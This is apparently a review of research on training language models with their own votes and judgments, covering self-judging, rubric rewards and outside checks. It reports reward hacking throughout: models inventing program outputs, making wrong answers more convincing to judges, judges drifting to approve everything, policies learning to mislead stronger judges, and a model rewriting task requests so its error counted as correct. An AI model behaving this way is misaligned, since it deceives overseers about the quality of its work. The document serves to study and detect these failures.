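Random errors lowered scores by a few points, while errors tied to a word lowered them far more. The words "Certainly" and "python" had very different effects because they appeared with different ways of answering. Outputs containing "Certainly" usually went on to ordinary step-by-step arithmetic. In outputs containing "python", the model wrote a program it couldn't run and then made up the result, so rewarding the word taught it to stop calculating.

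Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with dozens of three-word phrases, measuring how often each appeared before training and whether outputs containing it were better or worse than average. "To the result" appeared in 12% of outputs, which were better than average, and a model trained with a checker that accepted the phrase ended at 68% accuracy. "Reason step by" was about as common, but outputs containing it were worse than average, and accuracy fell to 2%. Outputs containing "Let me verify" were also worse than average, but the phrase appeared in only 6% of outputs. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy. A developer could not have predicted these results from the checker's initial error rate.

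Length had a milder effect in this experiment than in the one by Wilson and colleagues. A checker that accepted every output within a certain range of lengths usually only slowed training, possibly because a model has trouble hitting a narrow range. The damage was greater when the range was wide or close to the length the model would have settled on anyway.

Wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes resemble self-judging more closely. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) collected wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used them as labels to train the same model. They first removed the 16.4% of examples that were unsuitable, mostly because the supposedly wrong answer was right. They say this flaw had made earlier studies too optimistic. Accuracy ended 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong labels than with clean data, and 9.8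 points lower with 100% wrong labels.

Even with every label wrong, the model gave more right answers on a single attempt than it had before training. But when given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before. Zhu and Kang attribute this to a loop of confirmation bias, in which the model easily earns rewards for mistakes it was already likely to make and stops exploring other solutions.

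### Where the two accounts meet

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the runs differed in length and in how they used labels. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps of 256 problems each, 6,656 in all, with no repeats. The standard run by He and colleagues reached that number after 104 steps, long before their most stable run collapsed. So both teams found that majority votes can work about as well as true answers early on.

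Even in the short runs, the model ended up more accurate when trained on true answers than on votes. After 20 steps on a standard set of 500 problems, single-answer accuracy had risen by 23.7 points with votes and by 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with votes (from 74.7% to 77.2%, after rounding), compared with 9.9 points with true answers. Most of the gain from votes was therefore sharpening, in which the model learned to give in one attempt the answer that had previously been its majority answer. The repaired problems show that the model also learned something beyond this, but it learned much more of it from true answers.

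Wilson and colleagues also looked at whether errors build up across steps. Over nine steps, the errors grew slightly faster than random errors would, but much more slowly than the true signal. This drift could become a collapse over hundreds of steps, but nobody has followed it that far. The model's outputs became much less predictable after step 15, and the paper does not analyse what happened after that.

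Fixed labels may explain why Zhu and Kang found more harm. Their model trained on the same wrong labels three times, whereas a majority vote produces new labels as the model changes. When Wilson and colleagues took labels from a frozen copy of the original model, the labels were almost as accurate as those from the current model but produced 63% of the true update, compared with 98%. In Zhu and Kang's extreme case, every label was also wrong, so the batches had no correct labels to outweigh the errors.

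Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model returns to the same problems repeatedly, but the model in He and colleagues' study went through 32 problems 600 times without collapsing. One possible explanation, which neither paper tests, is that errors on so few problems affect only the model's answers to those problems, while errors on several hundred are varied enough to change its general habits.

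Average accuracy can also hide sharpening. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority-vote training in which three models together lost the right answer on 21.6% of problems and learned it on 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy held steady or rose. Of the 46 training studies they reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model. Qwen models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so results from other families deserve extra weight.

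### From answers to preferences

None of these experiments used open-ended tasks, and He and colleagues explicitly leave out methods such as Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding procedure. Applying the results to stories or letters is therefore an inference.

Their closest test of self-judging used a puzzle in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and then checked it, and its verdict served as the reward. The accuracy of an instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so the model's verdicts could correct its first attempts. A model judging the tact of condolence letters probably has much less of this advantage.

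Preferences also lack a protection that majority voting has in mathematics. Wrong answers to a problem differ from one another, so even when the majority answer is wrong, most wrong answers don't match it and correctly receive no reward. When a judge compares two letters and picks the worse one, it rewards that letter and penalises the better one.

The errors are also more likely to be shared across prompts. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs of letters, 150 of the judge's 180 stable errors favoured the longer letter. Such errors keep pushing the model towards longer letters however many prompts the developer adds. In terms of the lens model, averaging makes the judge's influence more consistent, which improves accuracy only if the judge weighs the cues roughly as readers do.

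The harm from a preference for length depends on which other qualities longer answers tend to have. In that example, length by itself was unrelated to quality. Rewarding it would at first waste part of the training, much as rewarding "Certainly" did, and would do harm once the letters became longer than readers wanted. A preference for confidence could be worse when the model gives advice. If the model already sounds certain in many answers, and those answers are less reliable than its cautious ones, both conditions for the "python" kind of collapse are present.

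A developer could check this before training with the method Wilson and colleagues used. The developer would collect readers' verdicts on the same 1,000 pairs, calculate one update from them and another from the judge's verdicts, and compare the directions of the two updates. Comparing updates from two halves of the readers' verdicts would show how much agreement to expect given chance differences between prompts. In mathematics, the shared part of the true gradients outweighed the problem-specific part in batches of about 40 to 70 problems. Preferences may need much larger batches, especially where readers want different things, because their gradients would then also partly cancel.

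## How self-judging goes wrong and how it shows

The effects of self-judged training on a model are easy to see when the problems have answer keys. A researcher can hide the key, let the model train on its own verdicts, and then use the key to count how many of those verdicts were right.

### Approval without accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B using its own judgments of its answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged each answer without seeing the key. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones, trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, and ran the procedure for two iterations. A separate program compared the final answers with the key, but the model never received the results.

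On 1,319 new problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. Someone who saw only the verdicts would have concluded that the model could solve almost every problem. Over five iterations, the judge's acceptance rate stayed at about 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

To find out what had changed, Zhou gave the original judge wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out, with the error in the arithmetic. They were also shorter on average than the earlier ones, so a developer who watched only for padding would have missed them.

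Zhou also ran a control that used the same algorithm and problems but rewarded answers for matching the answer key. The gap between approval and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by 0.03. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the algorithm.

### How large the gap can get

The judge's pass rate $p$ combines the right answers it accepts with the wrong ones it accepts. With $a$ for accuracy, and $\rho^{+}$ and $\rho^{-}$ as before for the shares of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected:

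$$p = a(1 - \rho^{-}) + (1 - a)\rho^{+}$$

Subtracting accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

$$p - a = (1 - a)\rho^{+} - a\rho^{-} \le 1 - a$$

The inequality holds because $\rho^{+}$ cannot exceed 1. Before training, accuracy was 0.209. The judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of right ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. Training widened the gap to 0.735, close to the ceiling of 0.79.

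A model that gets most answers right leaves little room for such a gap, so Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low on easy problems by requiring a short structured answer with the model's reasoning mode switched off. The headline figures come from this setup. When the model was allowed to reason, on a related set of problems, it started at an accuracy of 0.84, which limited the gap to 0.16. The gap after training was only 0.09.

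Harder tasks can produce a gap between a model's approval of its work and its actual success rate, even when the model isn't handicapped. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, wrote programs that passed hidden tests at a rate of 0.30, and its approval exceeded that rate by 0.275 before any training. Zhou then had the model choose among 16 of its programs for each problem. The gap grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59 for the chosen one, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

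For condolence letters, a developer could define accuracy as the share that bereaved readers find acceptable. If that share is 30%, the judge's approval rate can exceed it by up to 70 percentage points. A developer can estimate the risk before training by multiplying the share of bad letters by the share of those that the judge approves. In Zhou's experiments, settings with a higher product later went wrong more badly. For example, Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and the gap between its approval rate and its accuracy grew much less.

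A judge that only compares drafts with each other gives no such warning, because the average win rate is always 0.50. The developer needs someone other than the judge to compare new drafts with a fixed set from the starting model.

### Why more judges did not help

Asking other models for a second opinion seems an obvious safeguard. Zhou had several judges score the same model's wrong answers from before and after training:

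| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

The other models were not involved in the training, but all of them accepted more wrong answers afterwards. The table shows the mildest of three runs. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

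The panel in the table would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training if the three judges' mistakes had been unrelated. Zhou's explanation is that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, so a more plausible mistake gains approval from all of them. Counting the votes differently doesn't fix this, as long as an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward made the judges accept more of the policy's wrong answers but did not change accuracy. The panel accepted 73% of the wrong answers, up from 41%, and Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85%, up from 56%.

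The failure does not happen every time. When Zhou repeated the procedure with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, approval rose without a rise in accuracy in three of five runs and stayed level in the other two. One run without the failure is therefore weak evidence that the procedure is safe. In the three runs that failed, the outputs also grew longer, whereas Qwen's had become shorter.

### Making the judge answer first

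Zhou next changed the judge's instructions. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain had little effect, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's cut that rate to 1.2%. The judge could see the model's answer in both cases.

A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 0.07. The judge with a false acceptance rate of 0.719 had been told to work independently, but it must have been influenced by the answers it was shown.

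Zhou also used independent solving as the training reward, this time hiding the model's answer until the judge had finished its own solution. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics still did not improve.

Having the judge answer first helps only if it can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge working alone, but 21% as a policy with its reasoning switched off. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved problems had up to 2,048 tokens to reason, while the judge that scored answers had 256, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an eight-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

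An essay or a letter has no final answer that a judge can compare with its own. Two good condolence letters may not share a single sentence, so a judge that wrote its own letter and accepted only exact matches would reject nearly everything. If it also accepted similar letters, it would cause sharpening by rewarding the model for writing what it already tends to write.

Zhou suggests that a judge of open-ended work could commit to a rubric instead, but leaves this to future work. Existing results are mixed. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged worse with rubrics it had written before seeing any responses. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples with misleading length, formatting or tone. The judges averaged between 36% and 54% accuracy without a rubric and between 64% and 84% with one. A good rubric therefore makes judges much harder to mislead, but the best of these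 judges still got about one example in six wrong.

### When the judge approves everything

In Zhou's experiment, the answers changed enough to mislead even the original judge. If the policy and the judge share weights, the judge can also become more lenient.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, explain why this is likely. Suppose $v_\theta(y)$ is the score that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to its own output $y$. The direction that most increases the average score has two parts:

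$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[v_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}[v_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta v_\theta(y)]$$

Training can raise the measured reward by making high-scoring outputs more probable and by raising the scores of outputs the model already writes. The second effect is zero if the judge is frozen. When the judge shares weights with the model, both effects raise the measured reward, but only the first can improve the work. Some training programs treat each score as a fixed number and so never calculate the second effect, but every update still changes the weights the judge uses.

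The team tested this on Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Cohere. The prompts set requirements such as a length limit or a word to avoid. The model wrote a response and then judged whether it met each item on a checklist. A program could check such requirements exactly, but the team used one only for evaluation. Within 400 steps, the model's score on IFEval, a test of 541 such prompts, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

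In what Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse, the judge comes to approve almost every criterion, whether or not the response meets it. Poor responses then earn high rewards. Once all the responses in a group earn full marks, their advantages are zero, so the group gives the policy no training signal.

When the judge was instead a frozen copy of the starting model, the IFEval score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. That run was shorter, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a weak frozen judge mainly wastes the training, while a weak judge that shares weights with the model being trained can make it worse.

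The team stabilised the shared model with several measures:

- The model judged each checklist item several times, and the reward depended on the share of approvals.
- It practised judging on examples with known labels.
- It also practised on its own recent responses, but only on items where its repeated verdicts largely agreed.
- A penalty discouraged approving votes on responses that had failed the checklist as a whole.

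With the labelled examples, three votes per item and a strong penalty, the score after 100 steps was 74.8%. A weaker penalty gave 75.6%. The version that added the model's recent responses reached 76.3%, or 77.0% with eight votes instead of three. The same starting model reached 82.4% in 200 steps when trained with a separate 20-billion-parameter judge. The stabilised version also used labelled examples, so the model was no longer learning only from its own verdicts.

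A judge that must choose between two drafts cannot approve both, but it can favor one because of its position. *Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a program that makes explainer videos and tries to improve itself, using a model to compare each new version with the old one. In three repeats, the judge preferred the new version on all eight topics. However, it chose the new version 48 times out of 48 when that version came second, but only 14 times out of 24 when it came first. When the judge scored the videos separately, the new version was ahead by 0.8 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Repeating the comparison made the result look more certain but did not correct the position bias.

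### Open-ended work that got worse

Researchers look for damage on open-ended tasks by comparing the trained model's work with the untrained model's. The clearest losses occur when the model was trained on something other than the task being tested.

In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. The method relies on answers that a program can check. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way and had GPT-4o compare its creative writing with the untrained model's. GPT-4o preferred the trained model in 48.8% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 46.5% on another. Comparing the untrained model with itself gave 51.2% and 51.0%. The eight-billion-parameter version scored slightly above 50% on both sets.

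Wang and colleagues conclude that R-Zero made the smaller model's writing worse, but their human evaluation does not support this. Readers preferred SpyRL's stories to R-Zero's 78.5% and 80.5% of the time on the two prompt sets. They preferred SpyRL's stories to the untrained model's slightly more often, 80.0% and 85.0% of the time. If R-Zero had made the writing worse, SpyRL should have beaten it more often than it beat the untrained model. The differences are small for 200 prompts per set, so the safest conclusion is that R-Zero neither helped nor hurt creative writing much.

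The loss was larger when Wang and colleagues trained the same model with the spy game on mathematics alone. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's creative writing to the untrained model's only 40.9% of the time. For a model that had practised writing summaries in the same game, the figure was 59.1%.

Kwan and colleagues found a similar loss in a baseline that they trained on about 9,000 curated prompts, many of them research questions. A frozen copy of each model graded the answers using rubrics from stronger models.

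| Model | Creative writing before | Creative writing after | Change in average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.9 | 21.0 | +3.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.8 | 12.8 | +8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5 | 11.9 | +9.0 |

Two of the three models became worse at creative writing while their overall averages rose, so a developer who looked only at the average would have considered all three runs successful.

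Their own method, SCOPE, also failed when they removed either of two safeguards. Without the check that each task is based on its source article, the model that sets the tasks drifted towards generic ones, and Qwen3-8B's average ended at 37.4, just below its 37.7 before training. Without the penalty on length, the average fell to 32.8. The model had shortened its private reasoning to make room for longer answers. Both versions kept pace with the full method for two rounds and failed only in the third, so testing after round two would not have revealed the problem.

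Even an accurate judge cannot make up for a poor list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models trained on rubric scores for medical answers. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Yet when other judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model presumably met the criteria at the expense of qualities that the rubric left out.

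Outside judges can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to mislead the stronger judge that evaluated them. One policy reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing test this way.

Few of these comparisons involve human readers, but one older experiment does. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model repeatedly scored and revised essays without any change to its weights, and people scored the same versions. The model's scores rose well above the human ones. On most parts of the rubric, human scores stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few. Scores from a model outside the revision loop stayed close to the human scores. A developer can run a similar check by asking the judge to score the text again without the revision history.

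### Worse writing or worse judging

When a model both writes drafts and judges them, a drop in quality could come from either role. A developer can find out which has deteriorated by holding one role fixed. If the original judge and a group of readers assess both old and new drafts, any change comes from the writing. To isolate changes in the judging, the developer can have the old and new judges assess the same old drafts.

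Few tests compare a self-trained judge with people on an open-ended task. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports one, in which a four-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on its own verdicts about moral arguments. Before and after training, the model compared pairs of arguments that people had already rated, with each pair presented in both orders. On the 6,433 pairs where both the trained and untrained versions gave a stable verdict, the two agreed with people equally often, about 82% of the time. These pairs are probably easier than the rest, since the comparison excludes any on which either version's verdict was unstable.

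Earlier studies found small and sometimes temporary gains. Yuan and colleagues' judge gained three points of agreement with people over two self-judged rounds. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge's agreement also improved, but the gain did not last through the later rounds. According to the paper, this was probably because the model's newer responses no longer resembled the human ones in the test.

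A programming model's judgment also seems to have worsened as its programming improved. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model that compared pairs of its own successful software repairs. Every ten training steps, the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts against those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement fell somewhat at later checkpoints, but the model kept solving more tasks. Automatic tests had already confirmed that both repairs worked, so a poor verdict could do little harm, whereas a model that judges letters has no such tests to limit the harm.

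Ordinary training can also affect a model's writing and its judging differently. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed models through the usual stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, without any self-judging. The models' stories became more predictable, but as judges they did not develop a stronger preference for predictable stories. When asked which story was more creative, however, every trained judge failed a basic check that the raw models passed. A judge's overall preferences can therefore stay much the same while it gets worse at applying one criterion.

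### Signs and tests

Some failures take time to appear. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A developer should therefore repeat the tests during the run and not rely on any single sign of failure. Response length, for example, can change in either direction. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that training with the same rubric made responses much longer under several judges, whereas Zhou's most convincing mistakes were shorter than the earlier ones.

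The tests below need at most a few hundred extra verdicts or a small sample of readers' choices.

| Failure | Visible sign | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes become more convincing | The judge approves more while accuracy or readers' ratings stay flat | Mix in problems with a hidden answer key; for letters, ask readers to compare about 100 old and new drafts |
| The judge approves everything | Nearly every item passes, and drafts in a group earn the same reward | Give the judge letters that answer a different prompt, and count how many it approves |
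| The judge rewards length | Average length climbs from round to round | Pad the worse draft with stock phrases and see whether the verdict changes |
| The judge chooses by position | Drafts in one position win far more than half the time | Swap the order of each pair |
| The rubric leaves out something important | Rubric scores rise but the drafts read no better | Ask readers which whole draft they prefer, without showing them the rubric |
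| Several judges share a mistake | All the models agree, but readers do not | Ask readers about a sample of the unanimous verdicts |
| Another skill gets worse | The average rises while one kind of task declines | Compare with the untrained model separately for each kind of task |
| The judge itself changes | Its verdicts on old drafts no longer match its earlier ones | Rejudge a fixed set of pairs for which readers' choices are known |

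## Adding outside evidence to the loop

If a judge makes the same error in all its verdicts, more verdicts from that judge cannot correct it. Correcting it requires outside evidence, which takes time and money to gather, so a developer needs to know how little is enough and where in the loop it must be added. The most detailed experiment on this comes from programming, where the researchers knew exactly which of the model's beliefs were false.

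### Three conditions for correcting a false belief

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write its own exercises. Each exercise paired an English request, such as counting the prices in a list that are at or below a limit, with a Python program that carried it out on one example. The program's output served as the answer key. The same model then tried each exercise eight times, seeing only the request and the example. The team trained it on solutions that matched the key, using only exercises it had solved one to seven times.

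Before the first round, the team trained the model to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n". For the list 3, 5, 8 and a limit of 5, the right count is 2, but the misreading gives 1. For training to correct this belief directly, three things have to happen:

- The model writes an exercise on which the belief gives a wrong answer. Here, the limit itself has to be in the list.
- The answer key contradicts the belief.
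- The model sometimes gives the right answer, so that there is a correct solution to train on.

The model's own programs failed the second condition because they contained the same misreading of the request. Running a program shows only what it does, so running these could not reveal the misreading. They gave the wrong count on all 431 exercises that the team could check in the first round of one run. After three rounds, at most 3% of the model's test answers were correct in each of four runs.

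Chauhan and colleagues then took the answer key from programs written by a copy of the model from before the misreading. After three rounds, between 23% and 58% of answers were right. The team treats this as an upper limit, because developers rarely have a model they know lacks the error.

Running the model's own programs did correct mistakes about Python itself. The original model usually answered that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds it to 54. The share of answers with this mistake fell from about 61% to 4%, because Python's behaviour does not depend on the model's answer.

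A second planted error shows why the third condition matters. The team trained the model to count from zero when asked for the k-th smallest number, and it then did so almost every time. In the first round of one run, the outside key was right on 395 of 428 such exercises, but only one exercise passed the filter. After six rounds, 96% of the model's answers still had the error. A model that gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts will produce it within eight attempts on fewer than 1% of exercises. In one other run, the error rate fell to 61%, and the team could not explain why.

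Outside evidence can correct a model that treats long letters as kinder when some prompts call for a short letter, readers say the short letter is better, and the model still writes a short draft at least occasionally. Training on the model's own judgments can eliminate short drafts within a few rounds, so readers' choices are more useful early in a run than after the damage is visible.

### New mistakes in place of the old one

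The team also tested the model on lists with no value equal to the limit, where the misreading does no harm. As training corrected the misreading, the model began to wrongly count values above the limit in these lists. The table shows results from the longest run.

| Round | Right count when the limit is in the list | Count too high when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 7% |
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
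| 3 | 58% | 38% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 5 | 83% | 40% |
| 6 | 88% | 46% |

In the other three runs, the model counted too high on 18% to 24% of answers after three rounds. One answer counted a price of 17 as at most 16. Chauhan and colleagues call this a replacement rule, a new rule that fits the corrections but fails where the old belief was right. A developer who tested only cases the old belief got wrong would have seen nearly complete success.

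This may be because only 4 of the 10,924 exercises left the limit out of the list, so a rule of counting up to the next value in the list fitted almost every correction. The filter may also have contributed, because it checked only final answers. In 11% of the training solutions the team could analyse, the reasoning included a value above the limit but still reached the right total. A third possible cause is that the examples that planted the misreading also always had the limit in the list. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

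The team asked for the missing cases, lists that left out the limit, but the model produced none in 2,061 exercises. It often changed the request instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count". This made the misreading correct by definition, so it matched even the outside key. A version of the model without the planted error left the limit out of 27% of its lists, but it also rewrote many of the requests.

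Readers' corrections could have the same side effect. If readers choose the shorter letter in every correction, the model may learn that shorter is always better. The developer therefore also needs corrections on prompts where a long letter is welcome, and has to read the prompts to confirm that they ask for what the developer intended.

### How much checking is enough

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that a small amount of outside checking recovers most of what training on self-generated rewards loses. The original studies support this conclusion only under certain conditions.

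*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines majority voting with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. For each mathematics problem, the system takes the model's most common answer and looks for a proof that it is right. If it finds one, it rewards the outputs that gave that answer. This requires only one check per problem at each step, however many outputs the model writes. If it finds no proof, the system still relies on the model's votes, but it gives the majority answer a small penalty and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. For example, if four of eight outputs give 7, two give 9 and the other two each give a different answer, the rewards favour 9.

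The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote with proof check | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority answer rewarded even without a proof | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

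The models did about as well with the proof check as with true answers. Of the answers the check accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for the language-model judge. The check accepted wrong answers mainly because of errors in translating problems into formal language.

The first and last rows should describe the same training, because a reward that the majority answer earns with or without a proof is a majority vote, yet they differ by up to 7.3 points. Chen and colleagues take the last row as evidence that rewarding unproved answers speeds up collapse. But unless the two versions differed in some way that the paper does not describe, the gap comes from variation between runs, which can therefore exceed the proof check's advantage over voting of 0.9 to 2.8 points. The steadier rise in accuracy during training is better evidence for the check than these averages.

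A developer can also obtain correct answers for some of the problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Self-Belief Misleads* for 20% of about 17,400 problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
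| True answers where the model's answers varied most, votes for the rest | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| True answers for a targeted 20%, doubtful votes discarded | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labeling randomly chosen problems did not help, partly because a true answer changes nothing when the majority vote was already right. Requesting labels for the problems where the model's answers varied most did little better. A label changes the update most when the majority answer is wrong but a sizeable minority of answers are right. Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers on the labels they had already obtained, one to predict which votes were wrong and the other to predict how much a correction would change the update.

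Besides targeting labels, their method also differed by using votes for at most a quarter of the problems and discarding the rest. When the team used full knowledge of the answers to choose which 20% to label but kept all the other votes, the scores were only 22.8, 35.0 and 39.5. Training on the random 20% alone also worked better than adding votes for the other 80%. Discarding doubtful self-judgments may therefore matter as much as choosing which problems to label.

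A third option is to replace the flawed judge with a trusted one at regular intervals. Egashira and colleagues tried this with the arithmetic checkers they had planted errors in. When the flawed checker had held accuracy below its normal level, using a correct checker at every tenth step was enough for the model to eventually reach that level. When the flawed checker had caused a collapse, a correct checker at every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required one at every second step. The model usually kept the habit that the flawed checker rewarded and combined it with correct arithmetic. The flawed checker then approved every answer, which gives no training signal, so the model learned only from the correct checker.

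Those runs used 64 problems per step for 500 steps. If a reader's choice between two letters replaced each correct check, using readers at one step in ten would require 3,200 choices, and using them at every second step would require 16,000. Each choice costs from one dollar to more than ten, so the totals would be at least $3,200 and $16,000, respectively. The right frequency for letters may be quite different, since it depends on how harmful the judge's error is.

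Even poor outside evidence can be useful if it only adjusts the model's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 25% to 39% of the answers a tool approved were right. Giving those answers extra weight in a vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using the tool as a strict filter made results worse.

### Outside evidence on open-ended tasks

A condolence letter contains no proof to check, and there is no correct answer to compare it with. Some open-ended judgments, such as forecasts, can be checked against what later happened, but most need evidence from people or another model.

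People can check a sample of the judge's verdicts. The experiment with targeted labels suggests including pairs on which the judge gives consistent verdicts, since the harmful mistakes may be among them. A developer could start with a random sample, find out which kinds of pairs the judge gets wrong, and use the rest of the budget to check more of those.

People can also supply a rubric, a set of criteria that the judge applies to thousands of drafts, but it corrects only the mistakes that someone thought to mention. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that rubrics reflect expert guidance, ideally from human experts or a high-quality substitute. Gupta and Joshi report from this work that a model trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. Experts may find it easier to comment on a draft than to write general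 rules, and *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that derives criteria from their inline comments. In five of six fields, the refined rubrics covered more of a reference rubric than the initial ones did, though they also included slightly more unsuitable criteria on average. A language model made those assessments, so they do not show that experts would prefer the resulting verdicts.

A different model is cheaper than readers, but it may share the error. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, rewards from a language-model judge were clearly better than majority votes for only one of three models. Having a stronger model write its own reference answer worked somewhat better, with averages of 35.1, 32.0 and 41.8. This fits the earlier finding that judges should commit to an answer first. In the "at most" experiment, even the copy of the model that supplied the outside key counted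 from zero on 5% to 34% of the relevant exercises.

User feedback comes from the people the work is for, but a model can learn from it to please users without helping them. When a user asks for a condolence letter, their edits may be more informative than polite thanks, because they show which sentence was wrong and what should replace it. The edits still reflect the sender's taste, which may differ from the bereaved reader's.

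Many open-ended tasks also have parts that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels each rubric criterion as verifiable or fuzzy. A program checks the verifiable ones against a known target, and a language model judges the others. For a letter, a program could check the father's name and the length limit. This prevents the judge from overlooking a wrong name, but it provides no evidence about whether the letter is tactful.

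### Kimi K2 and the hope of transfer

Checkable tasks would be far more useful if practising on them also made a model better at judging qualities such as tact. The Chinese company Moonshot AI built this idea into the training of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters released in 2025. According to its technical report, the model writes several responses to an open-ended prompt, then acts as critic and compares them in pairs using rubrics. The rubrics include general criteria such as clarity and relevance, criteria meant to prevent tricks such as opening with praise for the user, and criteria that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of request.

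The critic first learns from existing preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating it with the model's recent outputs on tasks with verifiable rewards. The critic can then learn from verified results which answers were right, and its training keeps up with changes in the model's output. Moonshot hopes this also keeps the critic's subjective verdicts accurate.

The technical report does not test this step separately. Kimi K2's overall quality is weak evidence for it, because the model also benefited from human preference data, human criteria and much other training. The report acknowledges that the rubrics may favour responses that sound confident, even on ambiguous questions. Practice on mathematics would not necessarily correct that preference, since a confident tone might accompany right answers in mathematics but bad advice elsewhere.

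Later work has not settled the matter. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses reference material that only the judge can see, and hypothesizes that habits such as precision and calibrated uncertainty may carry over to other tasks. The spy game provides the most encouraging evidence, since its voters learned from a question with a definite answer and people preferred the trained model's stories. But the experiment did not measure whether the voters' taste in stories had moved closer to people's.

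Other results suggest that transfer is limited. Reward models that were good at spotting faults did little better than guessing when comparing two sound creative texts. As one model got better at programming, its judgments of its own repairs agreed less with another model's. In the "at most" experiment, a correction did not reliably carry over from lists that contained the limit to lists that did not. Skill at writing answers does not transfer reliably either. After mathematical training with the proof check, instruction-following scores rose by 2.9 and 0.9 points in two models and fell by 4.3 in the third.

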